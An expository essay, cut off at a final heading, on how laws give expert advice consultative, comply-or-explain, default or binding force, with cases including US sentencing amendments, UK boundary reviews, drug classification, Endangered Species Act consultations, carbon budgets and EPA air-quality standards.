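# Institutions that give expert advice binding or default force

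## What it means for expert advice to have legal force

Expert advice has legal force when a law attaches a consequence to ignoring it. Governments take advice from expert bodies on most of what they regulate, and the leader who receives it can usually accept, amend or ignore it. But some laws require the leader to ask for the advice or respond to it publicly, and others let the advice take effect automatically unless someone with authority stops it. The adviser can be a commission, a panel, an office or, in principle, an AI system, and the leader can be a minister, an agency head or a whole legislature.

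The US Sentencing Commission writes the guidelines that federal judges start from when they sentence. Some of its advice has legal force and some does not, under procedures set out in Section 994 of the U.S. Code's *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure*. If the Commission thinks the maximum penalty for a crime is too high or too low, it recommends a change to Congress. Congress may ignore the recommendation, in which case the penalty stays the same. If the Commission wants to amend its own guidelines, it sends Congress the amendment with its reasons by May 1. The amendment then takes effect at least 180 days later, and by November 1 at the latest, unless Congress passes an Act to change or reject it. The Commission announced that its 2026 amendments would apply from November 1 unless Congress acted.

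Congress almost never intervenes to stop proposed amendments to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines. Sidhu and Wilhelm (2025), in *Amending the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines*, counted more than 800 proposed amendments between 1987 and 2024, of which Congress rejected two.

Britain has used a weaker and then a stronger procedure to give legal force to the House of Commons constituencies drawn by its four Boundary Commissions. The commissions gave the government their final reports in September 2018, and ministers laid them before Parliament but never put them into effect. The law required a minister to bring forward a draft order, but Parliament had to approve it. No order had passed by March 2020, when the government gave up the policy behind the new map, a cut from 650 seats to 600. According to the Cabinet Office's *Parliamentary Constituencies Act 2020 Explanatory Notes* (2020), the Act cancelled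 the duty to implement the 2018 reports and abolished the parliamentary vote for later reviews. The Boundary Commission for England's *Parliamentary Constituencies Act 2020 passed* (2020) lists the return to 650 seats among the key changes. The commission delivered its next recommendations in June 2023, the order followed in November, and the 2024 general election was the first on the new boundaries, according to Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure. Until then, English constituencies had rested on electorate data from 2000. The change in procedure may not fully explain the different outcomes, because the government had dropped the policy behind the 2018 map and had itself chosen the 650 seats used for the 2023 map. Still, after 2020 a government that disliked the map could not have let it lapse by declining to hold a vote.

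### The working parts

Every arrangement that gives expert advice legal force has the same parts. Somebody appoints the adviser, and a statute limits what the adviser may decide. An event or measurement, called the trigger, starts the procedure. A default determines what happens if nobody acts. Somebody can override the advice, meaning lawfully set it aside, by a prescribed route. A court or an auditor may review the result, or there may be no review.

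Appointments can matter more than any later step in the process. The Senate must confirm the members of the Sentencing Commission, and the Commission needs four votes to issue anything. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Review of Proposed Amendments to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (2023), the Commission had too few confirmed members for a quorum from 2019 to 2022, so it could propose no amendments even though it still had the legal power to make law by default. The British rules address a different danger, that politicians will sit on the bodies that draw their seats. They bar every member of the House of Commons from the Boundary Commissions except the Speaker, who formally chairs each one.

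In both countries, legislators settle much of the policy before the experts begin. Parliament fixes the number of constituencies and requires all but a handful to have electorates within 5 percent of the average. Congress limits how wide a range of prison terms the Sentencing Commission may set. The top of the range may exceed the bottom by at most 25 percent or six months, whichever is greater, with an exception for the longest terms. Congress also requires terms at or near the maximum for certain repeat offenders.

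In both cases, a date set in law triggers the advice. The Boundary Commissions had to report before July 2023 and must report again before October 2031 and every eighth year after that. Other laws require advice when a measurement, such as a spending forecast, passes a set limit. A fixed date stops leaders from avoiding advice by never asking for it, although they can move the date. A 2013 Act pushed back the deadline for an earlier boundary review from 2013 to 2018.

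The routes for an override differ a good deal. Congress must pass an ordinary statute through both chambers, with either the president's signature or enough votes to defeat a veto, and it has no fast-track procedure for this. It has succeeded once, in 1995, after the Sentencing Commission sent it 27 amendments. One would have treated crack and powder cocaine alike by weight, although a 1986 statute had set a ratio of 100 to 1 for mandatory minimum penalties. Senator Spencer Abraham introduced a bill against that amendment and another on money laundering on September 18, and President Clinton signed it on October 30, two days before the amendments were due to take effect. A British minister has no comparable power. The minister must submit the order within four months of the date when all the reports are before Parliament. If "exceptional circumstances" prevent that, the minister must explain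 them to Parliament within ten sitting days, and again every twenty sitting days until the order is submitted. Only a Boundary Commission can propose changes to its own recommendations. Parliament can still rewrite the Act, as the Cabinet Office acknowledged.

British law bars the courts from questioning the validity of a boundary order, whereas judges consider the American sentencing guidelines in every case. Congress designed the guidelines to be mandatory, but they are now advisory, and a judge who departs from the range must record the reason in writing. An amendment to the guidelines therefore has less force against the judge who applies it than against Congress.

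### Degrees of force

Laws give advice six main degrees of force, listed here from the weakest to the strongest.

| Degree | What the law requires | How a leader can lawfully refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to consult | The leader asks for the advice before deciding | By deciding otherwise |
| Duty to give reasons | The leader states the grounds for the decision, whatever it is | By deciding otherwise on grounds that withstand scrutiny |
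| Comply or explain | The leader follows the advice or publishes reasons for not doing so | By answering the advice itself in public |
| Automatic effect unless overridden | Nothing; the advice takes effect on a set date | By acting in time to stop or change it |
| All-or-nothing vote | The leader takes or leaves a whole package | By giving up every item in it |
| Full delegation | Nothing; the adviser decides | Only by changing the law |

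Advice has default force if it takes effect unless someone with authority acts to stop it. It has binding force if the leader has no lawful way to refuse it. The boundary recommendations are binding on a British minister but not on Parliament, which can legislate to override them.

The 1995 episode also helps to explain why an all-or-nothing vote ranks above ordinary automatic effect. Congress rejected two of the 27 amendments and let the others take effect. Under an all-or-nothing rule, members who objected to the cocaine amendment would have had to reject all 27 to stop it, and some would probably have accepted it instead.

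This ranking is based on legal form, and the order can be reversed in practice. If the press is paying attention, a duty to publish reasons may constrain a minister more than an automatic rule that a friendly majority can quickly suspend.

### Lack of knowledge and temptation

Leaders may go against good advice because they don't know what is best, or because they do know but are tempted to do something else, such as when an election is near, a donor objects or the cost falls on their own district. Franchino (2002) used a similar distinction in a study of 601 provisions of European Union legislation. That distinction, between delegating for efficiency and delegating for credibility, came from the political scientist Giandomenico Majone.

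A leader who lacks only knowledge seldom needs to be compelled to follow expert advice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a leader and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. Some projects are so bad that a leader who has learned nothing would be foolish to guess, so the leader approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, provided their aims do not clash too badly. The subordinate then has real authority without any legal right to decide.

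There is a case for force even here, and it runs through the adviser's effort. Let E be the chance that the leader learns the facts and e the chance that the adviser does. The leader's best project is worth B to the leader, and the adviser's favorite is worth a fraction α of that on average. Leaving aside the cost of the leader's own research, a leader who keeps the final say can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB,

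and a leader who hands the decision over can expect

eαB + (1 − e)EB.

With the invented values B = 10, α = 0.8, E = 0.2 and e = 0.6, the leader gets 5.84 by keeping the final say and 5.6 by delegating. Delegating yields less because the adviser's preference prevails when both sides know the facts. But an adviser whom nobody can overrule has more reason to do the research. If delegation raises e above 0.64, the leader does better by delegating, so in this example a small increase in effort outweighs the loss of control.

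Another argument for giving expert advice legal force is that advice without it may not be candid. An adviser whose aims differ from the leader's has a motive to slant the report, and a leader who knows this discounts it. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) shows that a leader does better to delegate the decision to the better-informed party than to listen and then decide, as long as the conflict of aims is not too large relative to the leader's uncertainty. Keeping a veto over the delegated decision usually makes the leader worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

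Both arguments assume that the leader has found a competent adviser whose aims are reasonably close to the leader's own. This is a strong assumption, because a leader who needs advice may not know enough to choose the right adviser. The legislators who choose the adviser and write the law may know no more than the leader does, and if they choose badly, legal force makes the mistake harder to correct.

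Legal force is more clearly useful when leaders know the right answer but are tempted to depart from it. Repeating the advice won't help, but a penalty for departing from it can change what they do. Members of Parliament who vote on a new electoral map, for example, are voting on their own seats, and advice about population figures doesn't remove that interest. The standard example in economics is monetary policy, where a government that has promised low inflation can gain from breaking the promise. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the plan that was best in advance is no longer the most attractive choice when it is time to act. Alesina and Tabellini (2003), in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, include it among the conditions that favor unelected officials, along with a need for special technical ability and the presence of small, powerful groups with large stakes. They find elected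 politicians more efficient where the public's preferences may shift and flexibility is valuable, or where a decision has to fit with many other policies.

In Maskin and Tirole's model in *The Politician and the Judge*, the need to win reelection lets voters screen and discipline officials, but it can also tempt officials to pander to public opinion and neglect minorities. Taking a decision away from elected leaders removes both the pandering and the discipline. Legislators seem aware of the risk of losing that discipline. Franchino was surprised to find that European laws placed statutory constraints more often on powers delegated for credibility than on powers delegated for efficiency, even though an adviser meant to resist political pressure would seem to need more freedom.

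Real disputes over expert advice can seldom be classed simply as cases of ignorance or of temptation. In 1989 the Supreme Court defended the Sentencing Commission for its expertise, describing the development of proportionate penalties for hundreds of crimes as an "intricate, labor-intensive task" suited to an expert body. But in 1995 the commissioners agreed unanimously only that the 100 to 1 cocaine ratio should go, and they chose a 1 to 1 ratio by four votes to three. The statute gave that decision the same default force as a unanimous one. A member of Congress could have voted against it for fear of looking soft on crime or because they sincerely agreed with the three dissenters.

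### The override cost

Suppose a leader receives unwanted advice. Following it harms the leader by an amount d, through lost votes, angry allies or policy the leader believes to be wrong. Setting it aside harms the leader by an amount c, the override cost, through lost votes, lost time, publicity or legal risk. The leader overrides the advice when d is greater than c.

Suppose d is spread evenly from 0 to 10 across all cases of unwanted advice. If nothing deters an override (c = 0), the leader sets aside practically all of the advice. If c = 3, the leader follows the advice whenever d is below 3, so 30 percent of it stands. If c rises to 8, 80 percent stands.

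If mistakes by either side do equal harm, giving advice legal force benefits the public only if the adviser is right more often than the leader in the cases where the law changes the decision. Suppose the law turns 30 out of 100 disagreements in the adviser's favour, and one side is right in each. If the adviser is right in 18 of the 30, the law prevents 18 mistakes and causes 12. If the adviser is right in only 12, the law prevents 12 mistakes and causes 18. An adviser's overall record does not settle whether the law helps. An adviser and a leader might agree, correctly, on 90 questions out of 100, with the adviser right on four of the ten they dispute. That adviser is right 94 percent of the time, but giving its advice more force would still make decisions worse if the disputes that go its way follow the same pattern.

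The 30 cases are also the ones the leader cares least about. Making advice moderately hard to override stops a leader from giving in to small temptations but not large ones, and the large ones are often the reason for having the law. Making it very hard to override stops those too, but it also stops a leader who resists because following the advice would be a disaster. This happens because d reflects only how strongly the leader objects, whether or not the objection is a good one.

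Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, offers a way around this. She argues that scholars of central banks had tended to treat the penalty for overriding an institution as either infinite or zero. In practice it lies in between and depends on who is watching, so she calls it an audience cost. Voters can punish a government severely but can distinguish only a few situations. A specialist audience of banks, unions and economists can understand a leader's excuse and forgive a justified departure, though it usually has less power to punish. With the right mix of audiences, the penalty is lower when the leader has a good reason. In the model, if c is 8 for a leader with a bad reason and 1 for a leader with a good one, 80 percent of unwanted advice stands in the first case and 10 percent in the second. No statute can guarantee such an audience, and Lohmann warns that countries that copy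 a successful institution's formal rules may not get its audience.

Advisers also respond to the override cost. In Lohmann's earlier paper, *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), a government can dismiss its central banker at a cost, and in extreme conditions the banker gives way to avoid dismissal. An adviser in the simple model would likewise trim a recommendation from d = 5 to just under 3. The leader would then never override the adviser, even though the adviser has only partial influence. This makes the Sentencing Commission's record of two rejections in more than 800 amendments hard to interpret. Congress may have trusted the experts, lacked the time to oppose them, or received only amendments it could accept. The Congressional Research Service notes that consultation before submission can help the Commission judge what is politically viable and avoid a rejection.

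Finally, c should measure the difficulty of the easiest way to avoid the advice. A law may require both chambers to vote to reject an amendment, but a legislature may also be able to leave seats on the advisory body empty or cut its budget, which may attract less attention than an open vote.

These questions now arise for AI because governments may soon have AI advisers that outperform their own experts on many subjects. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, proposes building and testing AI tools that advise decision-makers before a period of very rapid AI-driven change begins. A law that made such advice hard to refuse might restrain a leader tempted to ignore it, but it would also give legal weight to a system whose developer can change its behavior.

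## Duties to consult experts and rules to comply or explain

British drug law gives expert advice the weakest degree of legal force, a duty to consult. The *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971* sorts controlled drugs into Classes A, B and C, with the heaviest penalties for Class A. To ban a drug or move it between classes, the home secretary lays a draft order before Parliament, and both Houses vote on it. The home secretary must first consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), unless the council itself recommended the change. The same duty covers the rules on who may lawfully handle a drug, and *The Misuse of Drugs Regulations 2001* open by recording that the minister had consulted the council. The Act does not oblige the minister to agree with the council or to answer it. The home secretary also appoints the council's members, who must number at least twenty, and picks its chair.

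Ministers followed the council's advice on cannabis for years, moving it from Class B to the milder Class C in 2004. Gordon Brown's government asked for a new review in 2007. Most of the council wanted to leave the drug in Class C, but the home secretary, Jacqui Smith, returned it to Class B in January 2009, citing stronger strains and uncertain effects on mental health. The maximum sentence for possession rose from two years to five. A few weeks later ministers also rejected the council's advice to move ecstasy down from Class A.

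David Nutt, the psychopharmacologist who chaired the council, kept arguing in public. In October 2009 a research center published a lecture in which he criticized the cannabis decision and ranked alcohol and tobacco as more harmful than cannabis, LSD and ecstasy. Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, dismissed him, saying he could not be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy. Five other members resigned within two weeks.

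The resignations caused the government more trouble than rejecting the advice had. At that time the Act required the council to include people with experience in six fields, including veterinary medicine. When the council's vet resigned in March 2010, just as ministers wanted to ban the stimulant mephedrone, it was unclear whether the remaining members could lawfully give the advice that a ban required. Ministers still banned the drug, and Parliament removed the list of required fields in 2011. The government had meanwhile issued principles saying that ministers should publicly explain why they reject scientific advice, but these principles do not have the force of a statute.

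The case of nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, shows how easily a minister could override expert advice by 2023. Selling the drug for its psychoactive effect was already a crime under a 2016 Act, but possessing it was not. According to the ACMD (2023), the government told the council on February 7 to speed up a review already under way and finish it by the end of the month. The council advised keeping the drug under the 2016 Act, with better enforcement and other measures to reduce harm, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government plans to make nitrous oxide a controlled substance*. On March 23, seventeen days after the review appeared, the policing minister, Chris Philp (2023), replied that the government would make the drug Class C anyway. He cited a reported recent rise in harms and the drug's popularity among children and young people, and added that ministers had "full confidence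 in the scientific advice". The ban took effect that November.

Philp's letter is less contradictory than it looks. Pharmacologists can estimate how many people nitrous oxide injures, but whether litter and intimidation around parks justify a criminal record is a political question. The duty to consult still had an effect, because rejecting the council's advice meant the minister had to consult it again before writing rules for dentists, hospitals and caterers, who use the gas lawfully. The council sent that advice in August.

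### When ignoring advice is a legal risk

Section 7 of the US Endangered Species Act also imposes a duty to consult, but officials seldom dare to ignore the advice. A federal agency that plans to build, fund or license something first decides whether the project may affect a protected species. If so, it consults the Fish and Wildlife Service or, for most marine species, the National Marine Fisheries Service. The consultation stays informal if the service agrees that harm is unlikely. Otherwise the service writes a biological opinion on whether the project is likely to jeopardize the species' survival or damage its critical habitat. If the service concludes that it is, it must look for "reasonable and prudent alternatives", changes that would let the project go ahead without that result.

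The opinion's force comes mostly from the incidental take statement attached to it. The Act separately forbids anyone to "take" a protected animal, which includes killing, harming and harassing it. The statement estimates how much take the project will cause and, as the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) explains, exempts that take from the ban. An agency that rejects the opinion loses this protection.

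The Supreme Court described the effect in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). Ranchers and irrigation districts in Oregon had sued over an opinion that called for minimum water levels in two reservoirs to protect two species of fish. The government replied that the opinion was only advice and that the agency running the reservoirs made the real decision. The Court unanimously rejected this. Justice Scalia wrote that the agency was "technically free" to disregard the opinion, but its staff could then face fines and even prison. The agency would also have to justify its disagreement on biological questions outside its expertise. The opinion therefore had a "virtually determinative effect", and people it hurt could challenge it in court.

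Malcom and Li (2015), in *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision*, examined all 88,290 section 7 consultations that the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded from 2008 to April 2015. They found none that had stopped a project or forced extensive changes to it, although critics have long said that section 7 severely restricts development. The service handled 81,461 of the consultations informally, in a median of 13 days, and 6,829 formally, in a median of 62 days, according to Endangered Species Law and Policy's *Widely Divergent Views of Section 7 Consultation Described in PNAS Articles*. Only two ended in a finding that a project would jeopardize a species.

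Both authors worked for Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group. Clark (2016), then the group's president, compared their result with an older count for 1987 to 1991, when 73,560 consultations produced 350 jeopardy findings and blocked or cancelled 18 projects. Jeopardy findings had fallen from about one in 210 consultations to one in 44,000.

The fall has at least two possible explanations. Li told Congress that the service worked with agencies to reduce harm and avoid a jeopardy finding. Agencies may have learned to design safer projects because they feared the opinion, in which case the law had most of its effect before any opinion appeared. Or the service may have softened its findings to avoid a fight, like an adviser who weakens a recommendation to avoid being overridden. A count of stopped projects can't distinguish between these explanations. It also leaves out cost, an objection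 raised in a published reply, *Analysis of data on endangered species consultations*. A project can go ahead in a more expensive form. High Country News gives the example of California farmers, who at times received less irrigation water because of the Delta smelt, a small fish.

Marine consultations show more clearly what happens when the agency and the experts disagree. Evans, Malcom and Li (2019), in *Novel data show expert wildlife agencies are important to endangered species protection*, analyzed 24,893 consultations by the fisheries service from 2000 to 2017. The service found that 72 of the projects would jeopardize a species, but all 72 could go ahead if their sponsors accepted the alternatives. In 22 consultations, the service thought the project would jeopardize a species that the agency had predicted it would not harm. If agencies had been free to judge their own projects, those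 22 would have gone ahead without a full biological analysis.

Evans and colleagues also report that agencies underestimated the harm in 71 percent of disagreements. This seems inconsistent with their own table of findings for individual species, in which overestimates outnumber underestimates by about three to one. They assume that the service was right whenever it disagreed with an agency, so the data cannot show how often the law prevented or caused a mistake.

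### The committee that can set the advice aside

Congress created a lawful override in 1978, after the Supreme Court halted the Tellico Dam in Tennessee to save a small fish, the snail darter. A committee of senior federal officials and representatives of the affected states, nicknamed the "God Squad", can exempt a project from section 7. The ordinary procedure is slow and public. According to Kranz (2026), *When National Security Meets Endangered Species*, it requires an application, a formal hearing before an administrative law judge, a report on the alternatives, and then five votes out of seven, with the states sharing one vote. To grant an exemption, the committee must find that no reasonable alternative exists and that the project's benefits outweigh those of other courses of action, and order measures to limit the damage.

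Before 2026 the committee had decided only three applications. In 1979 it voted unanimously to refuse an exemption for the Tellico Dam and to grant one for the Greyrocks Dam, which threatened whooping cranes. Later that year Congress exempted Tellico in a spending bill. In 1992 a divided committee exempted 13 timber sales in Oregon forests where the northern spotted owl lives. Environmental groups sued, alleging that the White House had privately lobbied members, and an appeals court ruled that the law forbade such off-the-record contacts. The government then withdrew the sales.

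President Trump ordered the committee in January 2025 to meet at least quarterly, but it first met on March 31, 2026, to consider oil and gas drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. The fisheries service had found in 2025 that without precautions the drilling could jeopardize Rice's whale, of which an estimated 51 remain. Acceptable alternatives existed, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the companies had been following them, which would have made an exemption harder to justify under the ordinary test. The administration instead used a clause that had never been used before, under which the committee "shall grant" an exemption if the secretary of defense finds it necessary for national security. *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling* (Brown 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said environmentalists' lawsuits threatened energy supplies while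 the United States was at war with Iran. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf*, Hegseth acknowledged that the lawsuits had not halted any drilling but argued that the government should remove the threat before they did.

*An Endangered Species Act Exemption Reveals Distrust of Process, Congress, and Courts* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) reports that the committee voted unanimously and finished its meeting within 15 minutes. The exemption covers existing leases and new ones issued through 2029. The committee's order keeps the existing protective measures, but the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program finds it unclear how anyone could now enforce them under the Act.

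Environmental groups challenged the exemption in several lawsuits. In May the Justice Department argued that one of them was in the wrong court because only appeals courts could hear it, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘God Squad’ Species Case Filed in the Wrong Court, DOJ Argues* (2026). In June a federal judge in Maryland dismissed an older suit that had sought a stricter opinion on the Gulf. Farah's *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis* (2026) reported that the judge considered the suit moot because of the exemption. The stated reason for setting the opinions aside in 2026 was the litigation over them, which *Bennett* had made worthwhile by giving the opinions so much weight.

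The administration has also weakened the penalty for ignoring the advice. In July 2026 it finalized a rule that narrows the meaning of "harm" in the ban on take, as the Associated Press' *Trump administration rolls back a key protection for imperiled wildlife* (2026) reported. The old definition included changes to habitat. If destroying habitat no longer counts as take, an agency whose project does only that has less need for an incidental take statement and faces less risk in ignoring the opinion attached to it. Section 7 still bans agencies from jeopardizing species, but the rule removes part of the peril that Justice Scalia described.

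### Comply or explain

In British company regulation, expert advice has more force than the drugs council's advice but less than a biological opinion. After several large businesses collapsed, among them Robert Maxwell's media empire, a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury published a code for company boards in 1992. It recommended, for example, that one person should not hold unchecked power as both chair and chief executive. The code was voluntary, but the London Stock Exchange required listed companies to state in their annual reports whether they had complied and to give reasons where they had not. The committee thought that no single set of rules would suit every company and that shareholders could judge the exceptions. Shareholders were expected to enforce the code by selling their shares or voting against directors who gave poor reasons.

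Researchers have since found that many explanations are uninformative. *Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) followed 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance rose over the period, but companies that departed from the code often gave a standard explanation that told shareholders little about the company's circumstances. A 2009 study of companies across the EU, conducted for the European Commission, judged only 39 percent of explanations sufficiently informative.

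Shareholders seem to have tolerated this. In *Comply or Explain*, MacNeil and Li (2006) studied large British companies that repeatedly departed from the code and concluded that investors accepted the departures when financial results were good. This suggests that investors relied on the share price instead of reading the companies' reasons. Yet good explanations can be informative. In a companion paper, *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All*, Arcot and Bruno found that companies that departed from the code for genuine reasons outperformed all others, including those that complied. Forcing every company to comply would therefore have made some of the best-run ones worse.

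So the rise in compliance is ambiguous too. Some companies probably improved their boards, while others may have complied superficially to avoid having to explain themselves. Ministers can face a similar incentive, because following mediocre advice attracts less attention than rejecting it for a good reason.

Financial regulators have tried to ensure that explanations get closer scrutiny. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, can make recommendations to Britain's two main financial regulators on a comply-or-explain basis. A regulator must then act as soon as reasonably practicable or give the committee its reasons for not acting. The regulators tend to act on the committee's recommendations. In June 2014 the committee advised limiting loans of 4.5 times a borrower's income or more to 15 percent of a lender's new mortgages,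 and the regulators had the limit in place by October. But the heads of both regulators sit on the committee, so they help make the recommendations their own organizations receive.

The European Systemic Risk Board, which has a similar task across the EU, can address recommendations to national governments as well as regulators. Recipients must report what they have done and justify any inaction. The Board grades the replies, and if it finds a justification inadequate, it informs the Council, where the member states' ministers meet. Grading makes boilerplate replies riskier, because someone who understands the subject has to read and judge each one. The Board still cannot compel a government to act, and the ministers it informs may themselves have ignored its recommendations. EU budget rules also use a version of comply or explain.

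### The seventh carbon budget

Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 applies a comply-or-explain rule to limits on greenhouse gas emissions. The Act commits the country to a long-term target, now net zero by 2050, and requires the government to set a legal cap on emissions, called a carbon budget, for every five-year period on the way. An independent body, the Climate Change Committee, recommends the level of each budget. The minister must take the advice into account and, if the draft order sets a different level, must publish the reasons.

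The most recent budget covers 2038 to 2042. In February 2025 the Committee recommended a cap of 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about 87 percent below 1990 levels. The House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee examined the advice at the government's invitation and endorsed the figure in March 2026, according to the timeline in ekavc's *Thinking through the UK’s seventh carbon budget*. The Act requires each budget to be set by June 30 of the twelfth year before its period begins, in this case 2026. The energy secretary, Ed Miliband, laid a draft order for 535 million tonnes on June 2, according to Hansard's *Tuesday 2nd June 2026* (2026). The Lords debated it on June 23 and defeated Conservative attempts to attach a statement of regret. On June 24, six days before the deadline, the Commons approved it by 238 votes to 94, according to CIBSE Journal's *MPs approve new target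 to cut carbon by 87% by 2042*.

The deadline does not give the Committee's advice default force. If Miliband had done nothing, no budget would have taken effect on July 1. He would have breached a statutory duty, and somebody would have had to take him to court.

Governments led by both main parties have now set seven carbon budgets at the recommended level, except that the fifth differed over whether to count international shipping. No minister has yet had to publish reasons for choosing another level. This is the best evidence that publicity can keep leaders to expert advice, since the Committee cannot punish anyone and ministers could lawfully have refused each time. But budgets are set twelve years ahead, so the minister who signs one has to do little to meet it. Governments have been slower to adopt the necessary policies, which require spending and lose votes now. In 2024 the Committee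 found credible plans for only about a third of the cuts needed to meet the country's 2030 target. It reports on progress every year and the government must respond, but this did not close the gap. The High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's climate plans did not meet the Act's requirements, and ministers had to rewrite them.

The Act remains in force, but the agreement behind it has broken down. The Commons passed the bill in 2008 by 463 votes to 3. The Conservatives, who supported it then, promised in October 2025 to repeal it, and Carbon Brief's *Q&A* notes that they and Reform UK have both pledged to abandon the 2050 goal. Even if it left the Act in place, a government elected on that pledge could easily explain a weaker carbon budget by stating that voters had asked for one. The people most likely to object would be those who had voted against that government.

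## Court review of an agency's reasons for rejecting expert advice

A British minister who rejects the Climate Change Committee's advice answers mainly to Parliament and the public, but an American agency that rejects expert advice may also have to satisfy a judge. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires federal courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". Under the mildest form of arbitrary-and-capricious review, a court checks only whether the agency had some rational basis for its decision. Around 1970 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to national regulations, began to apply a stricter form called hard-look review. Its judges read the record closely to see whether the agency had taken a hard look at the main problems.

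The Supreme Court endorsed much of this approach in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Reagan administration had cancelled a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. It reasoned that nearly all carmakers would choose belts that drivers could detach, so the rule might save few lives. The justices unanimously found this reasoning inadequate because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. Under the Court's test, a decision is arbitrary if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. A decision is also arbitrary if it is so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of opinion could explain it.

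Judges apply this test only to the reasons the agency gave when it acted. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), in which the Supreme Court refused to uphold an order of the Securities and Exchange Commission on grounds the commission had not relied on. Government lawyers therefore can't defend a decision in court with a new justification. But the agency can reconsider the matter itself. The commission did so, reached the same result for different reasons, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947.

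### The clean air committee

The Clean Air Act also expressly requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to answer an expert panel when it sets national standards limiting common air pollutants. A primary standard must protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and a secondary standard must protect public welfare, which includes crops, wildlife and visibility. The EPA must review each standard at least every five years. Its staff compile the research, and the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, whose seven members the EPA's administrator appoints, recommends any changes. If the EPA's proposal departs from the committee's advice in an important respect, the agency must explain why. After public comment, the EPA issues a final rule, which opponents can challenge in the D.C. Circuit.

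The EPA began one such review, of fine particles, in October 1997. These particles come mostly from burning fuel, and studies link them to early death and to heart and lung disease. By 2003 the review had missed its five-year deadline, and environmental groups sued to force a decision. In January 2006 the EPA proposed to keep the annual limit at 15 micrograms per cubic meter of air. The committee and medical and public health groups objected and urged a level between 12 and 14. The EPA kept the limit at 15 in its final rule that October.

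States and environmental groups challenged the rule in court and won. In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. EPA* (2009), the D.C. Circuit said it gave an agency "an extreme degree of deference" when the agency evaluates scientific data, but still found that the EPA had not adequately explained why a limit of 15 would protect people, including vulnerable groups. The EPA had not properly addressed the risks of short-term exposure or the evidence that long-term exposure causes illness. The court also rejected the EPA's conclusion that its secondary standards would protect visibility, another point on which the committee had objected. The court upheld the EPA's decisions to drop the annual limit on coarse particles and keep the daily limit at its existing level, both of which the committee had supported.

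Legal Planet's *The importance of outside advisors and career staff* (2009) concluded that courts give significant weight to the views of independent advisers and career staff even when political appointees override them. The committee had no power to stop the rule, but its objections gave the challengers expert arguments that the agency had to answer.

The next case went better for the EPA. In 2008 it lowered the primary standard for ozone, the main ingredient of smog, from 0.08 to 0.075 parts per million. The committee had recommended a standard between 0.060 and 0.070. The EPA replied that a limit below 0.075 would bring significant further benefits only if health risks continued at concentrations well below those tested in the key experiments on volunteers, and if the links between ozone and poor health found in population studies were causal at those lower levels. The agency was "not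 prepared to make these assumptions". It thought a stricter limit would be less likely to improve health and more likely to require unnecessary cuts in pollution.

Mississippi and industry groups sued because they thought the standard was too strict, while New York, other states and environmental groups thought it was too weak. In the D.C. Circuit's *State of Mississippi v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), both sides lost on the primary standard. The judges said they did not look at the decision "as would a scientist" and held the agency only to "minimal standards of rationality". JD Supra's *Mississippi v. EPA* found industry's defeat unsurprising because the committee had wanted an even lower limit. The challengers who wanted a stricter standard lost even though the committee's advice supported them. According to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Environmental* (2013),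 the court let the EPA depart from the advice because the advice mixed science with policy, and the agency could decide the policy differently.

The EPA lost the first case and won the second because of how it explained its decisions. In both, its limit was about 7 percent above the top of the range that the advisers wanted. But in 2006 the agency left a gap in its reasoning about evidence of harm, while in 2008 it stated which assumptions it would not make. The form of the advice probably mattered too. When a committee recommends a limit, it is partly judging how much risk the public should bear, and an administrator can claim that judgment as their own. A separate finding that people suffer harm at a given concentration would be harder to dismiss without scientific reasons.

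The EPA did lose on the secondary ozone standard. It had agreed with the committee that exposure accumulated over a growing season was the best measure of harm to plants, but it set a standard identical to the one for human health, measured over eight hours. The D.C. Circuit sent the standard back because the agency had never determined what level of protection the public welfare required.

The ozone challengers waited more than five years for this mixed result, from the first petition in May 2008 to the opinion in July 2013 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Ozone NAAQS Litigation Group, et al. v. EPA*, 2013). The court paused the case for much of that time so that the Obama administration could reconsider the standard. In September 2011 President Obama told the EPA to drop the reconsideration, a decision environmentalists called the "Friday Smog Massacre" (Lazarus, *NAAQS*, 2013). Several parties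 challenged the withdrawal, but the court dismissed their petitions because the agency had taken no final action. The EPA did not adopt a limit of 0.070 parts per million until 2015.

### The endangerment finding

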